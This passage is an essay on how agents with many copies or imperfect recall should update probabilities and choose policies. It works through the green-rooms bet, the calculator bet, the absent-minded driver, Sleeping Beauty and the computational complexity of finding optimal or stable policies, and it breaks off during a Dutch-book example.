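It makes no difference whether Sleeping Beauty chooses an act or a policy, because every waking gives her the same observation and one output applies to all of them. Conditioning on being awake does make a difference, because she needs an anthropic rule if she has already updated P on being awake, but not if she sets FDT(awake) using a prior P.

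## Counting the same evidence twice

When an agent conditions on an observation, she gives more weight to worlds in which more of her instances observe the same thing. If her choice also determines what all those instances do, the same worlds gain weight again when she adds up the results of that choice. This *double counting* of instances can lead her to accept a bet that, before the observation, she would have wanted every instance to refuse.

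### The green rooms

Yudkowsky gave an early example in 2009. An agent goes to sleep, and an experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that the agent does not know, which serves as a fair coin. If the digit is 1, twenty copies of her wake up, 18 in green rooms and 2 in red ones. If it is 0, 2 wake up in green rooms and 18 in red ones. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He will do it only if they all say yes. The agent cares equally about all her copies, and she knows that those in green rooms will answer alike because they are in the same situation.

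Saying yes in a green room yields 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 on tails. Before she falls asleep, this plan has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so she hopes her copies will refuse.

A copy who wakes in a green room reasons that this was nine times as likely on heads, and raises her probability of heads to 90%. Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60. She and the other copies in green rooms all say yes, and so they carry out the plan worth −$20. The agent could foresee this, because she knew that at least two copies would wake in green rooms and become 90% confident of heads, however the coin landed.

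The $5.60 figure would be right for a different game, in which each copy who says yes sets off a separate round of payments. There would be 18 rounds on heads and 2 on tails, so the plan would be worth 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = $56. An average of ten copies wake in green rooms, so that is $5.60 per copy. But Yudkowsky's game has only one round. On heads, 18 copies each count the whole $12 that they produce together, after they have already treated their large number as evidence for heads.

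Yudkowsky at first suspected that adding up the gains of a variable number of copies caused the problem. He dropped this explanation when he found that the problem remains if the agent cares only about paperclips, and saying yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The plan to say yes is worth −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 after waking, even though the payoff no longer sums over copies. But the number of copies is still counted twice, because on heads 18 agents each take full credit for the same paperclip.

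Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only her share of the responsibility. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so she refuses. The same correction changes the expected payoff of $5.60 to −$2. The arithmetic works, but dividing responsibility fits FDT badly, because an FDT agent credits her choice with the whole result. Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion and leaned towards giving up anthropic updates instead. He was uneasy about that too, because an agent who never makes them seems unable to reject the hypothesis that she is a brain produced by a random fluctuation.

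### Twenty people and two buckets

A commenter called Psy-Kosh soon showed that the problem does not need copies. In this version, twenty people meet and agree on a plan. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, and another holds 18 red and 2 green. The digit of pi determines which bucket the experimenter uses. Each person draws a marble without seeing anyone else's, and everyone with a green marble answers the same question as before, with the same payments.

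The figures are again −$20 before the draw and $5.60 after drawing green. But the same twenty people exist either way, and a green marble is ordinary evidence about which bucket it came from. If the case is an argument against updating, it applies to much more than updating on one's own existence.

A small change to the rules makes updating harmless. Suppose the experimenter randomly picks one person with a green marble and lets her answer decide for everyone. Her chance of drawing green and being picked is 18/20 × 1/18 = 1/20 with the mostly green bucket and 2/20 × 1/2 = 1/20 with the other. If she conditions on both facts, her probability for the mostly green bucket returns to 50%, so she values "yes" at −$20 and refuses. She can safely treat the whole payoff as the result of her answer because exactly one person decides, whichever bucket was used.

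*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* reduces the game to ten people who want to help a charity. If a coin lands heads, one of them at random becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider. If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If every decider says "nay", it gets $700, and if they disagree, it gets nothing. Agreeing beforehand to say "yea" has an expected value of $550, so "nay" is the better plan. But someone who learns that she is a decider becomes 90% confident of tails and values "yea" at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

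Some readers answered with a version of Bostrom's correction, in which each of nine deciders claims a ninth of the result. "Yea" is then worth $110 and "nay" $140. Other readers objected to a decider's assumption that the rest will answer as she does. If she expects them to say "nay" as agreed, saying "yea" is worth only 0.1 × $100 = $10, so she keeps to the plan despite being 90% confident of tails. If she expects them to say "yea", she should say it too, since "nay" would be worth only 0.1 × $700 = $70. So a decider who treats the other answers as fixed can update and still keep to a good plan, though she would also keep to a bad one. She abandons the good plan only if she both updates and believes that her answer determines everyone's.

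### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a case in which an agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 1/2, then checks it with a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows that X is true. Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. Ordinarily she should refuse, because at 99% confidence the bet has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

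Now suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of her, each with her own calculator and the same offer. If X is true, about 0.99N of them see "true", and if X is false, about 0.01N do. She cares about the total that her copies win, and those who see "true" all choose as she does. If she first updates to 99% and then adds up the results, betting is worth

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N,

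and she accepts. By her probabilities before she read the calculator, the plan of betting on "true" is worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N.

Let p(w) be the prior probability of world w, n(w) the number of instances in w with the agent's evidence, and v(w) what each gains by accepting. The plan of accepting is worth the sum of p(w) × n(w) × v(w) over all worlds. Updating makes the agent's probability of w proportional to p(w) × n(w). If she then credits her choice with the total gain in w, n(w) × v(w), she ranks her options by the sum of p(w) × n(w)² × v(w), which counts the number of instances twice. In the calculator bet, n(w) is 99 times as large if X is true, so she bets as if the odds on X were 99² = 9,801 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. If the calculator is right only 60% of the time, she bets as if the odds were 2.25 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

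Two separate decisions, whether to update and whose bets to count, determine the most she will risk to win $1:

| | Counts only her own bet | Counts all the bets that match hers |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the calculator first | $99 | $9,801 |
| Uses the prior | $1 | $99 |

Both entries of $99 use the calculator's evidence exactly once. An agent who neither updates nor counts her copies' bets ignores the calculator altogether.

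A learning system could make the same error without following any decision theory. Suppose N identical learners play the calculator bet repeatedly, and each receives the total winnings of all N as its reward. When the bet wins, about 0.99N learners are rewarded for betting, but when it loses, only about 0.01N are penalised for it. Each learner's reward is already proportional to the number who bet, so the total reinforcement is proportional to the square of that number. This reinforcement favours betting even though the group loses money on average.

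### What the error depends on

The calculation assumes impartial values. An agent who cares only about her own winnings values the bet at −$9.01 however many copies she has. She still evaluates the green-room bet inconsistently, though. Before she knows her room, she expects to lose $1 by saying yes, but once she knows she is in a green room, she is certain to gain $1 by saying yes. The guard defects against the inmate for the same reason, which is that a selfish agent who learns her position stops caring about the people in the other one.

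It also assumes many copies, though far fewer than a vast universe would hold. If there are N copies, including herself, an agent who knows that her own calculator shows "true" expects 1 + 0.99(N − 1) of them to see "true" if X is true, and 1 + 0.01(N − 1) if X is false. If she is alone, both numbers are 1 and she risks up to $99. With two copies she risks up to about $195, and with ten about $900. With twelve or more, she accepts the $1,000 bet.

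The copies' choices must be correlated, though the correlation can be weak. If her choice gives no evidence about what the others do, she can count only her own bet, and updating gives the right answer. But if her betting makes each other copy with the same reading just one percentage point more likely to bet, then with a million copies she will still risk about $9,700, because her slight influence on so many other bets outweighs her own bet.

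Weak correlation also creates the opposite danger, that the evidence isn't counted at all. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* shows this by adding a bet to the red-jacket case, where one of ten people, picked at random, gets a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten get one if it lands tails. Everyone in red may take a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone in red who doesn't update on her jacket and counts only her own payoff values the deal at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2, and accepts. But before she knew whether she would get a jacket, the plan of accepting was worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to her. Refusing to update is therefore a remedy only for an agent whose choice also settles what the other instances do.

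Her decision can also be correlated with those of more copies than Christiano assumed. Suppose that all N copies bet if she does, each on whatever her own calculator shows. Whether or not X is true, 0.99N of them win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, for a total of −$9.01N. Because the total is the same either way, she refuses whether or not she has updated. When she considers only the copies who saw "true", she leaves out the losses of those who saw "false" if X is true.

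*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* calls the bets that an updating EDT agent makes "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". A commenter answered that such an agent is also correlated with similar agents across a vast universe who are betting on other questions, and that if she counts them all, she will bet at sensible odds. Finnveden accepted that this might be right but found it unsatisfying. The answer makes good betting depend on the present decision being a small one among many. An agent who thought one decision was important and widespread enough to outweigh the rest would have reason to double count there, where an error would do the most harm.

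### What happens to a follower of FDT

Christiano aimed the argument at EDT, but the calculation does not require the agent to treat her act as evidence. A follower of FDT chooses the output FDT(true), which determines the bets of about 0.99N copies if X is true and 0.01N if it is false. Whether X is true does not depend on that output, so her choice does not change the probability she assigns to X. If she had already raised that probability to 99%, she calculates an expected value of $0.88N for accepting the bet, so she accepts, as a follower of EDT does.

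Yudkowsky and Soares's equation avoids this double counting if P is a prior. The agent who sees "true" then sets FDT(true) with the probability of X still at 1/2, calculates an expected value of −$4.5N for accepting, and refuses. The calculator's evidence still affects her choice, because FDT(true) controls 99 times as many bets if X is true. If the possible loss were $50 instead of $1,000, the expected value would be 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $50 ≈ $0.25N, and she would accept. Christiano drew a similar conclusion about EDT, that conditioning describes part of the expected utility calculation and an agent should not also do it beforehand.

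If she has already updated P, as another passage in their paper allows, she again counts the same evidence twice. The ambiguity in the equation can therefore cost an agent money in a world with many instances.

Choosing whole policies does not help here, although it solved the problem of the $10 and $20 prizes. Considering all her possible observations together doesn't correct probabilities that the agent has already changed. Suppose she has updated to 99% and compares two policies. Betting only when the calculator shows "true" seems to her worth $0.88N, and betting on whatever the calculator shows seems worth −$9.01N. She picks the first, which is worth −$4.5N by the prior.

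Finnveden doubts that a limited agent can follow the obvious advice to keep one's prior and never update it. People do not have a complete prior. They work out probabilities when a question comes up, and these probabilities are probably inconsistent with one another. An agent has to reason and learn to get a usable prior, and it is unclear which of the changes she makes along the way are safe. Finnveden sees no obvious advantage for FDT over EDT on this point.

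### Evidence from a proof

One compromise is to update on the results of computations but not on observations, so that an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. A variant of the calculator bet poses a problem for this compromise. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be unrelated mathematical statements, each with probability 1/2, and let X be the statement that both are true, which has probability 1/4. An agent has time to attempt only one proof. She proves Y₁, which raises the probability of X to 1/2.

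Suppose half of her N copies attempted Y₁ and half Y₂, and everyone who attempted a true statement proved it. Everyone with a proof can take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1.50 if it is false. The agent treats her choice as determining what all of them do, whichever statement they proved. If X is true, all N have a proof and win. If X is false, Y₂ must be false, and only the N/2 who proved Y₁ bet and lose. She values betting at 0.5 × N × $1 − 0.5 × N/2 × $1.50 = $0.125N, and accepts.

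Before anyone attempted a proof, the four combinations of truth values were equally likely. All N copies win $1 in one of them, N/2 copies lose $1.50 in each of two others, and nobody bets in the last. The plan's expected value is therefore 0.25 × N × $1 − 0.5 × N/2 × $1.50 = −$0.125N. The fair odds after a proof are 1 to 1, but the agent bets as if they were 2 to 1 because she counts her proof twice. It raises her probability for X, and she then gives X more weight because twice as many copies have a proof if X is true.

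The case depends on the extra assumption that someone who proved Y₁ also decides for those who proved Y₂. If her choice covers only those who proved Y₁, then N/2 copies bet whether or not X is true, and she bets at the right odds. The same is true of an FDT agent who chooses her output on the input "proved Y₁" and treats her output on "proved Y₂" as independent. The calculation would be identical if the copies had measured one of two physical constants instead of proving something, so the example threatens updates on reasoning in the same way as it threatens other updates.

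One commenter in the same discussion suggested a limit on double counting. An agent needs some basic beliefs before she can reason about her choices. If she is correlated with someone who proved Y₂ and has never considered Y₁, then Y₁ cannot be among those beliefs, since the other person can reason without it. Perhaps she can revise the beliefs that all correlated agents share without counting them twice. Finnveden finds it implausible that all correlated agents would share the same basic beliefs. Two agents might build their priors from different sets of sentences, reach different probabilities for Y₁ and Y₂, and still be similar enough for their choices to be correlated. Each could then double count while building her prior. If she finished the prior before acting, her plans would at least be consistent over time, but if she kept refining it as she acted, they might not be.

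### Whether the second factor is an error

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* finds no principled objection to the agent with the calculator acting on both facts: her evidence makes one world more likely, and in that world her choice determines what more agents do. The number of copies who bet with her is a consequence of her choice, so she would miscalculate if she left it out. Jesse Clifton, replying to Finnveden, also sees nothing obviously wrong with the calculator bet. Clifton suggests a theory that reasons about counterfactuals, as FDT does, but still updates. Such a theory would keep the squared odds.

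A commenter replying to Finnveden supports this with a parallel case. A single agent reads a calculator that is correct with probability Q. A machine then makes N clones of her, with probability P if the reading is correct and 1 − P if it is wrong. When she sees "true", she learns that X is probably true and that she probably has many clones. If Q and P are both 0.99 and N is large, she should bet at odds of 9,801 to 1. According to the commenter, Christiano's case looks like double counting only because the same number, 0.99, appears in both factors.

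The two cases are alike for someone who has already updated. In both, she is 99% confident of X and expects about 99 times as many fellow bettors if X is true. The cases differ for someone who has not yet read the calculator. In the cloning case, the winners outnumber the losers, on average, by 0.99 × 0.99N to 0.01 × 0.01N, so the best plan uses odds of 9,801 to 1 as well. In Christiano's case, the ratio is 0.99N to 0.01N, and the best plan uses odds of 99 to 1. The cloning machine adds a second chance event to the calculator's error, whereas in Christiano's case the calculators' errors alone determine both how reliable her reading is and how many copies share it. The parallel therefore helps only someone who already thinks that her choice now need not follow the plan that was best before she read the calculator.

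Another commenter distrusts intuitions about the calculator bet because nobody has experience of acting alongside vast numbers of copies. That is a fair warning about Christiano's original set-up, but the squared weighting does not require a vast universe. Twelve copies are enough for the $1,000 bet. Twenty ordinary people with marbles will agree to refuse a trade, but if each then updates and assumes her answer determines everyone's, they will accept it at an average loss of $20.

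## Which update rules agree with the best plan made in advance

An agent can avoid double counting by either not updating or not taking credit for what her other instances do. Game theorists reached a similar result in the 1990s while studying the absent-minded driver problem. They and later writers proved which update rule fits each view of what a choice controls, and under what conditions.

### The absentminded driver

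Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows all of this in the bar, and he also knows that the two intersections look the same and that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

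A driver who does the same definite thing at every intersection never gets home. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. Tossing a coin at each intersection is better, because a quarter of the time he will continue at the first and exit at the second, and his expected payoff is 1.25. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

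His expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. To achieve this, he has to randomize afresh at each intersection. If he tossed one coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, he would get 0.5 on average, which is worse than always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit an earlier result by Isbell, prove that fresh randomizing can beat every definite plan only if the agent may make the same observation twice on one journey.

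The puzzle starts when he reaches an intersection. Suppose he can only make definite plans and has decided always to continue. He will pass both intersections, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now then seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice what he gets by continuing. He knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed, yet he now wants to drop the best plan he could make. If he goes on to infer that he would also have exited at the first intersection, he must conclude that this is the first one, where he should continue, and that returns him to his original plan.

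### Where he is and what he controls

The conflict can remain even when he can randomize, depending on the probability α he assigns to being at the first intersection and on which intersections his present choice applies to.

Under SIA, he weights each intersection by how often he expects to reach it. He reaches the first once and the second with probability p, so α = 1/(1 + p), which is 3/5 at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein define the same probabilities as long-run frequencies. If he made the trip repeatedly, three-fifths of the intersections he saw would be first ones.

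Under minimal-reference-class SSA, seeing an intersection rules out none of the three routes, because he sees at least one on each. He keeps the routes' original probabilities and divides each equally among the intersections on that route. This gives α = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2, or 2/3 at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein work mainly with the frequencies, but they find both rules reasonable and say they have no firm view on which is right.

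Suppose a driver who follows CDT and SIA left the bar planning to continue with probability p = 2/3 at each intersection. His present act does not cause what he does at the other intersection, so he assumes he follows the plan there. If he exits now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first intersection, he will exit at the next with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If this is the second, continuing gets him 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

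No other plan has this property. Under a plan p, the advantage of continuing now over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it. The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the plan's value as calculated in the bar, and the denominator is the number of intersections the driver expects to see. The general proofs use the same relation.

If he instead thinks that his choice settles what he does both now and at any later intersection, he changes his plan. He keeps α at 3/5 and looks for a new probability r of continuing. The expected payoff is 0.6 × (4r − 3r²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3r), which is highest at r = 1/3, where it is 1.8 instead of 1.6. But a driver whose plan is 1/3 should put α at 3/4, and he would then prefer 1/2. These revisions converge to p = 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar. His mistake is to hold fixed the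 chance that he has already passed the first intersection, even though a lower p would often have stopped him there.

If his choice covers every intersection he reaches, including past ones, he should use the halfer's rule. He then weights the three routes by their original probabilities under the p he is considering, so he again maximizes 4p − 3p² and picks p = 2/3. With SIA, he would give double weight to the two routes that have two intersections. He would then maximize 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), the average payoff per intersection instead of per trip, and pick p ≈ 0.53.

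The same calculations give an entry for each combination of beliefs and control, showing the p at which the driver settles and the value of that plan as judged in the bar.

| His choice settles what he does | SIA | Minimal-reference-class SSA |
|---|---|---|
| At this intersection only | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| At this one and any later one | 4/9, worth 1.19 | 1/2, worth 1.25 |
| At every intersection | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

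Only two of the six combinations reproduce the best plan. The minimal reference class also matters. If a driver whose choice covers every intersection also counts his time in the bar as an observer-moment, SSA gives extra weight to the longer routes, because two of their three moments are at intersections, compared with one of two on the shorter route. He then continues with a probability of about 0.61.

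### An argument about control

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox. They hold that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. At an intersection, he can decide only what he does there, though he knows that he will reason the same way at the other one. On this view, the optimal plan is also optimal to carry out, a point they repeat in *The Forgetful Passenger*.

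Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They call this assumption about control plausible but see no compelling reason to make it the only one. The driver will face identical circumstances at the next intersection, so they ask why he should believe that a change of mind here is a single event and no evidence about what he will do there. They report that other commentators chose other assumptions. Lipman describes a driver who expects to follow his new plan from now on, which leads to p = 4/9.

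Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, equally likely to move first, who each take the other's behaviour as given. If both agents use the same probability of continuing, the only equilibrium is 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues moves first and the driver gets home. A real driver could not carry it out, since he would have to act differently at intersections he cannot tell apart.

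Piccione and Rubinstein make a good objection to treating the other intersection as fixed, but it counts equally against the driver who settles at 4/9. If changing his mind now is evidence about what he will do at the next intersection, it is also evidence about what he did at the previous one, where he reasoned in the same circumstances. A driver who accepts this should let his choice cover both intersections, and he then needs the halfer's probabilities.

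### The general results

In their first paper, Piccione and Rubinstein generalize the driver's case to any finite decision problem with a single agent who may forget things. They prove that if her plan is ex ante optimal, she never gains by changing one act on one occasion, provided that she uses SIA's frequencies and treats her acts on all other occasions as fixed. A follower of CDT and SIA could therefore keep to any ex ante optimal policy. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham extend this approach to games with several players and prove that suitable equilibria always exist. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a negotiator with the driver's kind of memory likewise finds that her best plan is still optimal when an offer arrives.

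In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Briggs (2010) paired thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT. Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If each ticket costs c, then on Sunday the plan of buying at every waking has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 × ($1 − c) − 0.5 × c, so she should plan to pay up to $0.67. A thirder who counts only the ticket in front of her gives tails a probability of 2/3, and also pays up to $0.67. A halfer who counts both tickets on tails repeats Sunday's calculation and gets the same limit. But a halfer who counts one ticket pays no more than $0.50, and a thirder who counts both pays up to $0.80, so a bookmaker can exploit either of them.

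Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a theorem of this kind for what she calls a memoryless Cartesian environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and acts, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy depends only on its current observation. The agent and the environment affect each other only through the agent's observations and acts, and the expected number of steps is finite. The theorem is that every policy UDT could select in such an environment, meaning every globally best one, is consistent with CDT and SIA.

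The proof asks what happens when the agent changes her policy very slightly. For a policy π, let F(s) be the number of times she expects to be in state s. Among the states that produce observation o, SIA makes the probability of each proportional to F(s). Let Q(s, a) be her expected utility if she is in s, does a, and follows π afterwards. A follower of CDT and SIA is content with π if every act it uses on o has the highest value of

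Σ F(s) × Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o. Suppose that π sometimes uses an act b on o although another act, a, has a higher sum. Let the agent shift a small probability ε from b to a whenever she observes o. She is in state s on average F(s) times, so the shift adds about ε × Σ F(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] to the policy's ex ante value. The shift may also alter what she does at two or more steps of one history, but the chance of that is of the order of ε², and she can make ε small enough for it not to matter. The new policy is then better than π, so π was not the best. A globally best policy therefore never uses an act like b.

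If the driver raises p by ε, the plan's value changes by (4 − 6p)ε − 3ε². The first term is the gain he calculates if he follows CDT and SIA, multiplied by 1 + p, the number of intersections he expects to reach. His calculation leaves out the second term, which comes from trips on which the change affects what he does at both intersections.

The matching argument for EDT does not rely on small changes. When a follower of EDT considers doing a when she observes o, she supposes that she does a every time she observes o. Under the minimal rule, her probability for a complete history in which o occurs is its ex ante probability divided by the probability that o occurs at all. She then divides that probability equally among the k occurrences of o in that history. When she adds up the value of a over all the places where she might be, each history contributes k shares of 1/k, so k cancels.

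This leaves the ex ante value of the histories that contain o, divided by the probability that o occurs. Her response to o cannot change that probability, because she responds only once o has occurred, and it cannot change anything in histories where o never occurs. Ranking acts this way is therefore the same as ranking complete policies by ex ante value, with her responses to all other observations held fixed.

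These arguments require that the agent know how the environment works and that each history have a single utility shared by all her instances, so they don't cover the guard who cares only about the guard's payoff. They cover a predictor only if predicting her counts as a step at which she makes the same observation. The argument for EDT also requires that her response to one observation provide no evidence about her response to another. Without that condition, the result can fail.

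Oesterheld and Conitzer gave a general treatment for games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what she once knew. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates and proves their results. It calls a policy an equilibrium, for a given decision theory and update rule, if the player never wants to change her response to any observation she might make. Every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for EDT with the minimal rule, and every equilibrium for EDT with the minimal rule is also an equilibrium for CDT with SIA. The two kinds of equilibrium are the same if the player can never make the same observation twice in one history.

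### Stable plans that are not the best

Neither of these implications holds in reverse. Change the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on. His best plan is always to continue, which gets him 2. But suppose he plans always to exit. Then he can only be at the first intersection, where exiting gets him 1. If he continues, he expects to exit at the second intersection and get 0. A follower of CDT and SIA therefore exits, so the plan is stable even though it is worth half as much as the best one.

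With these payoffs the plan is worth 1 − p + 2p². Raising p from 0 to ε changes its value by −ε + 2ε². A follower of CDT and SIA considers only the first term, which is negative, so he stays at p = 0. But the total change is positive once ε is above 1/2, because driving on raises his payoff only if he does it twice. He would also accept p = 1/4, where exiting and continuing both seem worth 0.8, even though that plan is worth 0.875, the lowest value of any plan. CDT and SIA guarantee only that a slight change of policy would bring no gain in proportion to its size. A follower of EDT with the minimal rule compares all values of p directly and always continues.

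In the green rooms case, if each copy in a green room says yes with probability q, the plan is worth 0.5 × q¹⁸ × $12 − 0.5 × q² × $52. At q = 1 this is −$20, but the slope there is $56. Dividing that by the ten copies expected in green rooms gives the $5.60 that tempted each of them to say yes. So $5.60 is the right value for one copy's answer if all the others say yes regardless, and a follower of CDT and SIA does not count anything twice when she uses it. But she will go along with a unanimous yes, worth −$20, as readily as with a unanimous no, worth nothing.

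A similar thing can happen to the original driver. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein discuss Grove and Halpern's observation that he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but more highly at an intersection, even though he knew he would reach one. With SIA, he values it at 1.6 there. Suppose that at every intersection someone offers him 1.5 to end the trip. If he planned to refuse and to continue with probability 2/3, he refuses because 1.5 is less than 1.6. His plan is stable and brings him 4/3 on average, though he could have had 1.5 for certain by accepting the first offer.

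EDT with the minimal rule can also get stuck on a plan that isn't the best, but only when there is more than one observation. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses among L, C and R on one observation and between X and Y on another. Her expected utility is 5LRX + RY, where each letter stands for the probability of that act. Choosing C and X is worth 0, but it is stable under CDT and SIA because the payoff of 5 requires both L and R on the same run, and changing a single act can't achieve that. Under EDT she would switch from C to an even mixture of L and R, which is worth 5/4 with X. But if she starts from R and Y, worth 1, she stays there, because changing what she does on either observation alone would lower her expected utility.

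The $10 or $20 problem, in which an agent may settle for $10, has the same structure. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the loss has no upper limit, because the larger prize can be arbitrarily large without making the choice of the smaller one less stable.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

An agent with a perfect memory can find her best plan in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a forgetful agent, even deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Tewolde and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that this holds even if she has only one possible observation and no history takes more than three moves. No method can approximate the best value to any required precision in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and that precision, unless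 the complexity classes NP and ZPP are the same.

Equilibria for CDT with SIA are easier to find. The 2023 paper proves that they are exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for points where no small change brings a first-order improvement. An agent can therefore search for one with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust her policy in the direction that raises its ex ante value fastest. Finding one to very high precision is complete for the complexity class CLS, at least when she can put a lower bound on how often she makes each observation that she makes at all. Problems in CLS cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP. The 2024 paper adds that polynomial time is enough for a more modest precision.

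Finding an equilibrium for EDT with the minimal rule is of intermediate difficulty. If the number of acts per observation has a fixed limit, finding one to high precision is complete for PLS, a class researchers believe is larger than CLS. Without a limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can find one even to modest precision, unless NP equals ZPP. EDT differs from CDT here partly because a follower of CDT can check a policy by trying one act at a time, whereas a follower of EDT must compare every possible mixture of acts. Deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a given value is NP-hard for both theories.

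These are worst cases. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the methods perform on 61 problems. Some involve an agent who cannot tell a simulated test from real deployment, others involve a search in which the agent must forget private information, and the rest are random. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy when it finishes finished on only 28% of the problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Methods that look for CDT equilibria could handle millions of nodes. The most successful were forms of regret matching, which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far. Each form matched or beat every other method's value on at least 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent.

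In the main results, the local methods reached the best value on every problem where the solver finished and so established what that value was. But on three random problems with 24,000 to 42,000 nodes, the solver had found better policies by the time it stopped than the local methods typically did. In one case, its policy was worth 0.72, while the best from the local methods was worth 0.68. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem in which all their gradient and regret-matching methods end at an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

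The 2023 paper raises the question of whether easier computation is a reason to prefer CDT with SIA for some purposes. Easier computation is a reason to use the pair as a search method, but a weaker reason to treat it as a standard of rational choice, because an agent who has found a stable policy might still do much better with a very different one.

### The partner for functional decision theory

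A follower of FDT who sees an intersection sets one variable, FDT(intersection), which determines what he does at every intersection where he runs the same procedure. His choice covers the same intersections as an EDT follower's would, though for a different reason. The calculation depends only on what the choice covers, so FDT, like EDT, matches the best advance plan when paired with the minimal rule, not with SIA.

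If the driver uses Yudkowsky and Soares's equation with a prior, he maximizes 4p − 3p² by continuing with probability p = 2/3. If he first updates by the minimal rule, he gets the same answer, because seeing an intersection excludes no route. If he first updates by SIA, he continues with probability 0.53 and averages about 0.06 less per trip. He may still find SIA convincing as an account of belief and say that he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5. But he cannot also use SIA's route probabilities to weight the results of what he does at both intersections.

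FDT with the minimal rule is sure to agree with the best plan made in advance only under the conditions of the argument for EDT. That argument assumes that a response to an observation makes no difference in histories where the observation never occurs. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who sees heads and updates by the minimal rule refuses to pay, although her response to heads also affects what she gets on tails. This violates the assumption, unless Omega's prediction is itself an occasion on which she sees heads.

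When there are several observations, someone who follows the printed equation may also stay with R and Y, because she chooses one output at a time and takes the other as given. The version of FDT that uses the prior to compare whole policies would choose the mixture worth 5/4. In general, however, following that version requires finding the ex ante optimal policy, which is NP-hard.

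## Whether a predictable loss shows that updating is wrong

A driver who updates by SIA and lets his choice cover both intersections loses a little on the average trip. Such an agent will also accept other bets because she expects to gain from each one, even though she can work out in advance that together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call it diachronic if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. Many philosophers think that only an irrational agent would fall for a Dutch book, so this seems to show that she should not have updated.

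### Briggs's bets

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, devised a Dutch book for Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $15 + 2ε if the coin lands heads and loses $15 − ε if it lands tails, where ε is a tiny amount such as a cent. At each waking he offers her a bet that loses $20 − ε on heads and wins $5 + ε on tails. If she accepts every bet, she ends up with

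- $15 + 2ε − ($20 − ε) = −$5 + 3ε on heads
- −($15 − ε) + 2 × ($5 + ε) = −$5 + 3ε on tails.

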